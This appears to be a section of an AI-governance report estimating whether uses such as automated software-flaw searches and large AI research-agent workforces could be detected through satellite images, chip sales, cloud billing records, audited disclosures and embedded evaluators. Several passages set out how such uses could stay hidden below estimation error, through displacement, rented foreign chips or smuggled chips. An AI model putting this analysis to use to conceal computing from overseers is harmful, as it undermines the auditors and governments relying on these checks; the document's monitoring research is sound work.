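A complete list of chip owners would not show who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they train and run their models on. At Omaha, for example, Epoch AI names Google as the owner but lists Google DeepMind only as a "speculative" user.

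Images, power data and purchase records show how much computing capacity exists, and sometimes whether it is running, but not what anyone is using it for. A building looks the same from outside whether its chips are answering customers' questions, training a model or searching for software flaws.

### Company accounts

Company accounts give some information about use because they separate the cost of serving customers from the cost of research, but they are published late. Anthropic published its figures for the first half of 2026 in October. Companies that aren't publicly traded generally don't have to publish accounts.

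The spending totals are probably more reliable than any outside estimate, but converting them to chips adds a large error. One per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter spending on computing, about $100 million, would pay for 30,000 H100s for the quarter at $1.50 an hour each, or 10,000 at the $4.50 that Google is paying SpaceX.

The categories are also very broad. A search costing $5 million, the amount assumed for the Navier–Stokes proof, would be 0.05 per cent of the quarter's bill and indistinguishable from Anthropic's other research spending.

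### Spreading inference over many sites

Most monitoring by satellite and power use depends on AI companies continuing to build very large data centres. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the growth of inference could weaken this monitoring. A large training run benefits from having its chips in one place, because they constantly exchange results. Requests from different users do not depend on one another, so a company can serve them from many locations. If inference takes a growing share of computing, developers will have less need for enormous sites, and governments will learn less by watching them. More companies could also supply the computing, which would make customer checks and chip export controls less effective.

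Inference can be spread across many buildings, but the largest models limit how small each site can be, because each copy has to run on several closely linked chips. The 72 linked chips of a GB200 system fit in one rack, which draws about 150 kilowatts. Even if each chip had only the 141 gigabytes of memory of an older H200, the rack could hold 10 terabytes, twice the size of the 10-trillion-weight model in Dean's forecast at 4 bits per weight. The chips running one copy therefore have to be in the same rack or a few neighboring racks, but inference doesn't require hundreds of racks in the same building.

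Ord is therefore right about what is technically possible, especially for searches, whose attempts are mostly independent. The argument is weaker for a workforce of research agents. The agents themselves can be spread out, but some of their experiments need many linked chips.

Spreading computing across many sites also raises costs, because each site needs its own copy of the model, enough users to fill its batches, and its own staff and cooling. Companies are still choosing to build very large sites. The 96 data centres that Epoch AI covers have 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment, an average of 157 megawatts each, although Epoch AI looks mainly for large ones. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 per cent to that power.

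The contrast with training may also weaken. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights on machines on different continents. Those models are at most a hundredth the size of Kimi K2.6, and it is unclear whether the technique can keep up with the best models.

Chips spread over more buildings still appear in the manufacturers' sales records. If Ord's prediction comes true, purchases will become a better guide to capacity than satellite images, at least for chips with known buyers.

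### What cloud providers can tell

Companies that rent out chips know much more than a satellite analyst, even if they never read a customer's data. For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues interviewed six providers and reviewed their privacy policies to find out what the providers record.

| Type of record | Examples | Do providers collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, payment details, internet addresses | Yes |
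| Billing | Type of hardware, hours of use | Yes |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes |
| Machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do |
| Job | Code and training data | No |

Billing records give an upper limit on the size of any job, since a customer cannot use more computing than it has rented:

Maximum computing = chips × operations per second per chip × seconds rented

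These records are also hard to falsify, because the provider itself allocates the chips.

Power and network records help identify the type of job. A large training run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy and exchanges data among them in regular patterns, with little traffic to the internet. Heim and colleagues cite programs trained on data from more than 3,000 jobs that could identify AI workloads of ten different designs with 95 per cent accuracy.

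They doubt that this accuracy would carry over to a commercial data centre. Researchers had run most of the test jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. A 5 per cent error rate is also a serious problem if the jobs of interest are rare. Suppose 100 jobs out of 10,000 are large training runs, and the program classifies 95 per cent of each kind of job correctly. It would correctly flag 95 of the training runs and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900 jobs, so only 16 per cent of its flags would be correct.

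More recently, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports that a classifier using only power recordings from a single H200 chip could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. The test included AI models that the classifier was not trained on. But the method needs a power probe on an individual chip, so it would suit an inspector inside a data centre and not someone reading the building's electricity meter.

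Ansari expects training and inference to become more alike in design, which may make them harder to tell apart. Reinforcement learning already mixes the two, because a model in training has to generate many answers to learn from.

Distinguishing training from inference would not help much with the uses that matter most here, because a search for proofs, a search for software flaws and an ordinary coding assistant are all inference. According to Heim and colleagues, a provider currently can't check such details without access to the customer's code or data. They see some promise in secure hardware that would let customers prove particular facts about a job without revealing the rest, but nobody had fully tested this in commercial use when they wrote.

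When a company sells access to its own model, customers' requests pass through its systems, and it may be able to read them, depending on its agreement with the customer. But Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that checking customers is harder for inference than for training. A provider can investigate a few customers who rent large clusters, but inference involves vast numbers of small requests, many of them sent by programs. The main legal thresholds for AI computing, such as the European Union's, apply only to training.

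Provider records have gaps as well. Each provider sees only its own machines, while a developer like Anthropic uses chips from several providers. If a developer runs its own data centres, no independent provider keeps records. Providers collect most of this information continuously, so there is no technical reason for delay, but outsiders receive it only if a law or contract requires providers to share it.

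The US government has recently tightened its control over remote use of chips, as the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Since 19 November 2026, advanced AI chips have needed a licence if they are in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. This should give US officials a better idea of who is renting chips abroad, but not of what the chips are being used for.

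### Publishing how companies use their chips

The most direct way for outsiders to learn how AI companies divide their computing is for the companies to report it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) includes such reporting among 14 proposed measures of how far companies have automated AI research. Companies would give separate figures for each of three stages of training, and for evaluation, experiments, internal inference and service to customers.

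The most useful comparison is between the computing a company uses for internal inference and the computing it uses to serve customers. The company may just be growing if both double, but if internal inference doubles while computing for customers stays the same, the company is probably using AI to do more of its research. The comparison is imperfect because more efficient models can reduce the computing needed for the same work, and a fall in customer demand can change the ratio without any change in research.

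Chan and colleagues think companies could produce these figures fairly easily, since they already track computing closely to control costs and plan training runs. But the figures would reveal a company's resources and research strategy to competitors, so they recommend confidential reports to governments, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public. They warn that most of their measures show automation only after it has happened, and that outsiders would find it hard to verify numbers that companies collect themselves.

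Dean and Larsen propose audited disclosures to address the problem of verification. A company would log each job's chip-hours, user, chip type and time. For inference, it would also log the model, the number of tokens and, unless it has agreed with the customer not to keep text, a transcript. It would link each research job to the agent that started it, so an auditor could count agents together with their experiments.

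People and AI systems would then sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. Work that improves both capabilities and safety would count as capabilities research. The company would publish the totals, for example every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

Dean and Larsen give two invented examples of such a report, one for a company that puts most of its computing into capabilities research and one for a company that has deliberately cut it back.

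| Category | Most computing in capabilities research | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

A change this large would be obvious in the reports, but smaller uses could stay hidden. Dean and Larsen say their basic method would fail against a determined attempt to mislead the auditor, and that extra checks could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all computing, the error would equal about 100,000 H100s at a company with 1.67 million, roughly Anthropic's total by mid-2026. An error of 6 per cent is also larger than the 4 per cent for other research in the first example.

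Each report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to appear. Suppose a project used 1 per cent of the computing in that category, about 670 H100s at the same company. If the auditor made 30 independent draws, the project's chance of appearing in one report would be:

1 − 0.99^30 = 26 per cent

A standing project would almost certainly appear at least once if reports came every two weeks for a year. Random sampling is therefore much better at finding such a project than at finding a search that finishes in a few days.

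The reports would not identify most uses that matter to national security. If a customer searched for software flaws, for example, the computing would count as serving customers. The categories are designed to show how fast a company is trying to improve its models, so they are most useful for measuring automated AI research. Dean and Larsen published the plan quickly and say they are not very confident in any one detail.

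### Assessors inside the companies

Outside experts have started working at AI companies, where they can see records that the public cannot. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place in banks. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

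OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Assessors with this kind of access could compare a company's claims about its computing with its internal logs, if the agreement covers those logs. That condition matters, since during METR's earlier work at Anthropic, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing.

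## Which uses fit inside existing capacity and which need more

Assessors who read a company's logs and analysts who count its chips both need to know which uses are large enough to look for. The table compares the computing needed for the uses in earlier sections with the capacity of a company that runs the equivalent of 1.67 million H100s, roughly Anthropic's total in mid-2026.

| Use | Time | H100-equivalents | Megawatts before cooling | Share of the company's chips |
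|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search of one code base | one week | 40 | 0.06 | 0.002% |
| Searches of 10,000 code bases | one year | 7,600 | 11 | 0.5% |
| Campaign on 4,000 research problems | 30 days | 1,900 to 18,500 | 2.7 to 27 | 0.1–1.1% |
| 30,000 agents | continuous | 13,000 to 79,000 | 11 to 66 | 0.8–4.7% |
| 30,000 agents and their experiments | continuous | 253,000 to 319,000 | 360 to 415 | 15–19% |
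| 3 million agents | continuous | 1.3 million to 7.9 million | 1,100 to 6,600 | 78–470% |

The row with experiments assumes that every agent keeps one eight-chip server busy, which probably overstates the chips needed. At the same ratio, 3 million agents would need 24 million H100s for their experiments, more than chipmakers had sold in total by the end of 2025.

Measuring by spending gives similar results for the small uses. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that computing cost Anthropic 58 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter. On revenue of $17 billion, that is $9.9 billion, or about $1,240 a second. A $20,000 search equals about 16 seconds of that spending. The campaign on 4,000 problems equals 54 minutes if it costs $4 million and nine hours if it costs $40 million. A $200 million programme to search 10,000 code bases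 equals 0.5 per cent of a year's computing spending at that rate.

Three million agents would cost 26 to 158 per cent of Anthropic's annual computing budget, but they would need three times that share of its chips. The shares differ because the cost estimate uses the price of owning a GB300, about 90 cents an hour for each H100-equivalent it provides, while Anthropic's spending works out to about $2.70. The budget share therefore assumes that the company could get new chips for far less than it pays for its present ones.

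### Three outcomes

A company can run a new use of AI on idle chips, take chips from other work or add chips. To an outsider, the use is too small to distinguish from the error in their estimates, displaces other work, or requires visible new capacity.

Epoch AI's 90 per cent ranges suggest that a use taking less than 10 per cent of capacity would be too small to distinguish from the uncertainty in the estimate for any of the five developers it covers. SpaceXAI has the narrowest range, from 10 per cent below the central estimate to 14 per cent above it. OpenAI's range is from 28 per cent below to 25 per cent above, and Anthropic's is from 29 per cent below to 44 per cent above. For the company in the table, 10 per cent of capacity is 167,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 190 megawatts at Anthropic's average efficiency.

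This threshold may be somewhat too high. If Epoch AI makes the same error every year, it could estimate a company's growth more accurately than the total, and an unexpected jump of 10 per cent might attract attention.

Displacement depends on the deadline as well as the size of the use. It happens when:

Chips needed > idle chips + chips added before the deadline − extra chips that existing work needs by then

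Searching all 10,000 code bases in one week takes 397,000 H100s. If 7 per cent of the company's chips are idle, as in Dean and Larsen's invented reports, 117,000 are available. If its capacity grows fourfold a year, it adds 45,000 during the week. Even if no other work grows, the remaining 235,000 chips, or 14 per cent of the total, have to come from customers, training or experiments. The same searches would displace almost no other work if the company spread them over a year.

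Displacement doesn't change the number of chips, so even on a large scale it can't be seen in satellite images or sales records. Only customers, staff and assessors with access to internal records might notice it.

A use needs new capacity when it takes more chips than the company can or will free up. Analysts can reliably find new sites above about 10 megawatts, but they also need to know what the company would have built anyway to connect a site with an unusual use. If outsiders expect a company to grow from 1.67 million to 6.7 million H100-equivalents in a year, it would have to exceed that total by at least 10 per cent, or 670,000, before the surplus stood out. In a country with no large AI data centres, a single 10-megawatt building might stand out.

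### How soon growth absorbs a new use

Suppose a company's capacity is C and grows by a factor of g each year, and a new use takes an extra share x of today's capacity. Growth has covered the new use once:

C × g^t = C × (1 + x)

Solving for the time t, in years, gives:

t = ln(1 + x) ÷ ln(g)

If capacity for agent work grows 4.6-fold a year, as Li found for the world as a whole, about three weeks of growth would supply a use that needs an extra 10 per cent (ln 1.1 ÷ ln 4.6 = 0.062 years).

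| Extra capacity needed | Growth of 4.6-fold a year | 2.6-fold | 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 4 days | 9 days |
| 10% | 23 days | 36 days | 86 days |
| 50% | 97 days | 155 days | 1 year |
| 100% | 166 days | 265 days | 1.7 years |

The 2.6-fold column uses growth in raw computing, which is a better guide for training experiments. The last column is close to the growth Epoch AI expects at Huawei's Horinger site between August 2026 and early 2028.

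The formula assumes that existing work stands still and leaves all the new chips for the new use. In reality, customers are using much more AI. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of the year and $105 billion by August. If existing work grows by a factor of d each year and the company starts with no idle chips, the condition becomes:

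g^t − d^t = x

If capacity grows 4.6-fold a year and existing work grows fourfold, a new use that needs 10 per cent of current capacity takes almost five months to absorb, compared with three weeks if existing work doesn't grow. If existing work grows as fast as capacity, the company never absorbs the new use, which displaces other work for as long as it runs.

The new use can also grow. OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently been doubling roughly every month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). A use that starts at 1 per cent of a company's capacity and doubles monthly would reach 10 per cent in about four months and 100 per cent in about eight, even if capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, so growth this fast cannot last long.

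A single company may differ considerably from the world average because its chips arrive in blocks, when a contract starts or a building opens. Colossus 1 alone added the equivalent of 280,000 H100s, or 24 per cent of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. A company has room for a large use right after such a delivery but almost none just before it. Countries differ even more. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

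### A leading US company

At a company of Anthropic's size, each search in the table falls below the 10 per cent threshold, as do the 30,000 agents. Adding an eight-chip server for each agent brings the total to 15 to 19 per cent, which is above the threshold but within the range of error for Anthropic. If capacity grew fourfold a year and other work stayed the same, five to seven weeks of growth would add enough to cover even this larger use.

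Three million agents would require new capacity unless the company gave up most of its other work. They would need as much power as one to six campuses like the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle campus has 1.1 gigawatts of power and cost $35 billion.

Buildings on that scale would be visible, but Anthropic is already arranging to use many of them. According to an analysis by The Information, cited in 龙's Chinese news report *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*, Anthropic had contracted for at least 14.8 gigawatts in eleven months. The agents would need 7 to 45 per cent of that. Some of the capacity may never become available, because data centres face permit problems and shortages of parts, and either side can cancel the SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice.

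The spending commitments are similarly large. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to incur about $448 billion of them before the end of 2030. That averages roughly $105 billion a year, of which 3 million agents would cost $11 billion to $63 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also plans to set up its own data centres. Cloud providers would have no records of the work done there.

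Anthropic has already shown possible signs of displacement. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that the company's paying customers hit usage limits and outages because it had too few servers. Anthropic limited use at peak hours, and OpenAI responded by promising to double its own limits. A source told Axios that Anthropic also scheduled training around peak hours to reduce costs.

Commercial demand is a good explanation for all of this. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew 3.3-fold in the first quarter of 2026, from $9 billion to $30 billion, according to Epoch AI. A company whose computing grows fourfold a year adds only 41 per cent in a quarter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also indicated that he would rather lose some customers than buy so many chips that a fall in demand could bankrupt the company. Demand this strong would lead to usage limits even if Anthropic had started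 no new internal projects.

The number of tokens served to customers would help distinguish the two explanations. If customers are causing the shortage, that number should keep rising while the limits are in place. If an internal use has taken the chips, the number should level off or fall even though the company has as many chips as before. The test works best over a few weeks, before a new model or faster software changes how many tokens each chip can produce.

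Displacement within research would be harder to notice. The newsletter ChinaTalk quotes the researcher Lennart Heim as saying that research and serving customers compete for the same chips. A reader replied that research teams at the leading companies have computing budgets set in advance and queue enough experiments to keep their chips almost fully busy. If that is right, a new research project mostly delays other experiments, and customers notice nothing. The reader gave no evidence, and Axios' report about the timing of training suggests that research and customers share at least some chips. But a company has an obvious reason to take chips from its researchers before it turns away paying customers.

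### A Chinese company short of chips

The same uses would take up a very different share of the computing at a company with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, the estimated capacity of Horinger's three operating buildings. Few Chinese AI companies are likely to have more than that in China.

Searching 10,000 code bases over a year would take 9 per cent of the company's chips, and the campaign on 4,000 problems would take between 2 and 23 per cent for a month. Running 30,000 agents would take 16 to 98 per cent, not counting any experiments. To run that many, the company would have to cut back its service, delay its next model or find more chips. If its capacity grows 1.5-fold a year, it would need a full year of growth to absorb a use that takes an extra 50 per cent, even if customers' demand did not increase.

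Usage limits, price rises and late releases would be the signs to look for, but each also has ordinary causes. A popular new model can overwhelm a service within days. A company that sells close to cost, as Epoch AI believes Moonshot does, has to raise its prices when chips become more expensive, and hourly chip rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026. A release can be late because a training run failed or the model scored badly in tests. US rules on remote access to chips could also lead a company to limit its customers' usage, if it loses chips it rents abroad.

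Several of these signs together would be more informative, especially if they appeared when the company had lost no chips and its customers were not using more computing. Even then, they would show only that the chips were being used for something else. A large training run for an ordinary commercial model would produce the same signs as a government project.

The signs are even weaker for open models. Anyone can download Kimi K2.6 or GLM 5.3, so other companies can serve these models if their developers cut back. Customers might see little change, even if a developer had moved most of its own chips to other work.

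Outsiders also know less about how many chips Chinese companies have. In *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October, Stewart mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At an assumed $30,000 per H100-equivalent, that would be 100,000 H100-equivalents, more than Horinger's three buildings hold. A company with smuggled chips might run a large agent workforce without taking computing away from other uses, while an analyst who didn't know about the chips would expect signs of a shortage.

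### A state with few AI data centres

A state does not need much computing of its own to search for software flaws. The six Firefox attacks with GLM 5.3 cost about $1,000 each, and an eight-chip server could do that much computing in less than two days. These attacks were easier than a search for unknown flaws, because the model worked backwards from security fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received. Epoch AI's researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome.

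Using open models means accepting some delay. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The gap is larger for hacking, where GLM 5.3 scores about as well as closed models did six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Larger uses soon exceed such a state's capacity. Suppose it owns the equivalent of 5,000 H100s, which draw about 7 megawatts and so are hard to find by satellite. The search of 10,000 code bases would occupy all of them for 18 months. To finish in a year, the state would need 7,600 H100s drawing 11 megawatts, just above the limit of reliable detection. Newer GB200 chips could provide the same amount of computing with only about 6 megawatts.

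The campaign on 4,000 problems is easier to fit within existing capacity if the state can wait. Finishing it in 30 days would take 38 to 370 per cent of the state's chips, while spreading it over a year would take 3 to 30 per cent.

Thirty thousand agents could not wait in this way, and would need 2.6 to 16 times as many chips as the state has. A new building for those chips would draw at least 11 megawatts and could stand out in a country with few similar buildings. The state could instead rent chips abroad. Satellite analysts would then see nothing unusual, but the foreign provider would have billing records. If the state needed secrecy more than speed, it would probably do better to scale the work down and keep it at home.

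### An isolated government facility

An isolated facility cannot borrow chips from a commercial cloud when its own are all in use. The 10,000 searches would occupy all 2,560 AI chips in Venado, the Los Alamos machine, for about three years.

The absorption formula does not work here because the facility's capacity stays the same between purchases. That makes g equal to 1 and ln(g) equal to zero, so the formula has no solution. Until new machines arrive, every additional use has to fit into idle time or displace other work.

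When AI work displaces other work at such a facility, there are no commercial signs, because the facility has no paying customers and publishes no prices. The only people who notice are other scientists whose simulations start later. A reprioritised weapons programme or a broken cooling system would cause the same delays, and the scientists usually can't discuss them publicly.

New capacity can be just as hard to see, because three racks of Nvidia's Rubin chips would match all of Venado. At the same ratio, 30,000 agents would need 15 to 92 racks. An existing hall might hold 15 racks, but 92 would probably need new power and cooling equipment, which analysts could look for.

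The table below shows which uses fit inside existing capacity and which need more. Percentages and multiples compare the computing each use needs with the capacity of the actor's own chips over the periods in the opening table. The agent rows leave out experiments.

| Use | Leading US company | Chinese company | State with few data centres | Isolated facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code base | Lost | Lost | Lost (0.8%) | Lost (1.6%) |
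| 10,000 code bases | Lost (0.5%) | Lost or displacement (9%) | New or rented capacity (1.5 times) | New capacity (3 times) |
| 4,000 research problems | Lost (up to 1.1%) | Lost or displacement (2–23%) | Displacement or new capacity (0.4 to 4 times) | Displacement or new capacity (0.7 to 7 times) |
| 30,000 agents | Lost (up to 4.7%) | Displacement (16–98%) | New or rented capacity (2.6 to 16 times) | New capacity (5 to 31 times) |
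| 3 million agents | New capacity (0.8 to 4.7 times) | New capacity (16 to 98 times) | Out of reach | Out of reach |

### Searches compared with agent workforces

A single search needs far less computing than a large AI workforce, but the difference comes mainly from the number of targets and how quickly the work has to finish. Searching one code base in a week takes 40 H100s. Searching 10,000 in the same time takes 397,000, at least five times as many as running 30,000 agents. A team of 100 research agents would need only about 40 to 260 H100s, roughly what it takes to search one or a few code bases in a week.

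Comparing total computing gives a similar result. The 10,000 searches take 66.7 million chip-hours. A workforce of 30,000 agents uses 57 million a month at the upper estimate, so it would have to run for more than a month to match the searches. At the lower estimate, it would take about seven months.

The kind of use still matters. Most searches can wait for nights and weekends, but pausing the agents slows the research. Agents that train models also need chips for their experiments. At the leading US company, 30,000 agents would use less than 5 per cent of capacity without experiments and more than 15 per cent with the assumed experiments.

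### Falling costs and rising demand

A use of fixed size becomes easier to hide as the cost of AI falls. If costs fall 13-fold a year, the $200 million search programme will cost about $15 million a year from now and $1.2 million after two years. At $3 per chip-hour, running it for a year takes 7,600 H100s today, but would take about 590 a year from now and 45 after two years. The programme, which today needs a new data centre, could then fit easily among the state's 5,000 chips.

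An isolated facility would benefit less from falling costs, because part of the fall comes from better chips and the facility keeps its old ones. If better models and software alone provided the full 13-fold gain, the computing the programme needs would fall from three times Venado's capacity to 23 per cent of it in a year. With a smaller gain, the programme might displace most of Venado's other work for longer.

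Growth hides fixed uses at large companies even when the uses themselves become no cheaper. For a use that takes a share s of today's capacity, the time until it falls to 10 per cent is:

t = ln(s ÷ 0.1) ÷ ln(g)

With fourfold annual growth, 3 million agents would fall to that threshold after 1.5 to 2.8 years, assuming the company keeps the number of agents fixed and doesn't move them to larger models.

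Cheaper inference may instead increase total demand, as happened with coal in the nineteenth century, an example Ellis-Mohr and colleagues discuss. Axios similarly argues that AI companies' spending keeps rising because usage grows faster than costs fall. Recent revenue supports this. Epoch AI calculates that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has been growing 7.5-fold a year in 2026. If the price of a given level of performance fell 13-fold over the same period, that revenue could buy almost 100 times as much work of the same quality as a year earlier. Customers spent much of the money on better models, and new abilities attracted many of them, so falling prices do not explain all of the growth. Still, it is hard to argue that cheaper AI has reduced the need for chips so far.

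Demand for computing may eventually fall behind supply. Li and Bye estimate that if a fifth of the computing produced over the next two years served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. On its recent trend, the leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. That would pay for 19 to 38 per cent of that fifth at current prices, and more if prices fell. If a large surplus developed, a company could run an AI workforce of millions on its idle chips without displacing paying customers or putting up new buildings.

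As AI gets cheaper to run, demand grows more for some uses than for others. A country that has searched its 10,000 code bases can search them again, but each further pass over unchanged code should find fewer flaws, so the country will eventually save more from lower prices than it wants to spend on more searches. Automated research has no such list to finish, so a company that can run its agents for half the price has good reason to run twice as many, as long as it has enough chips to test their ideas.
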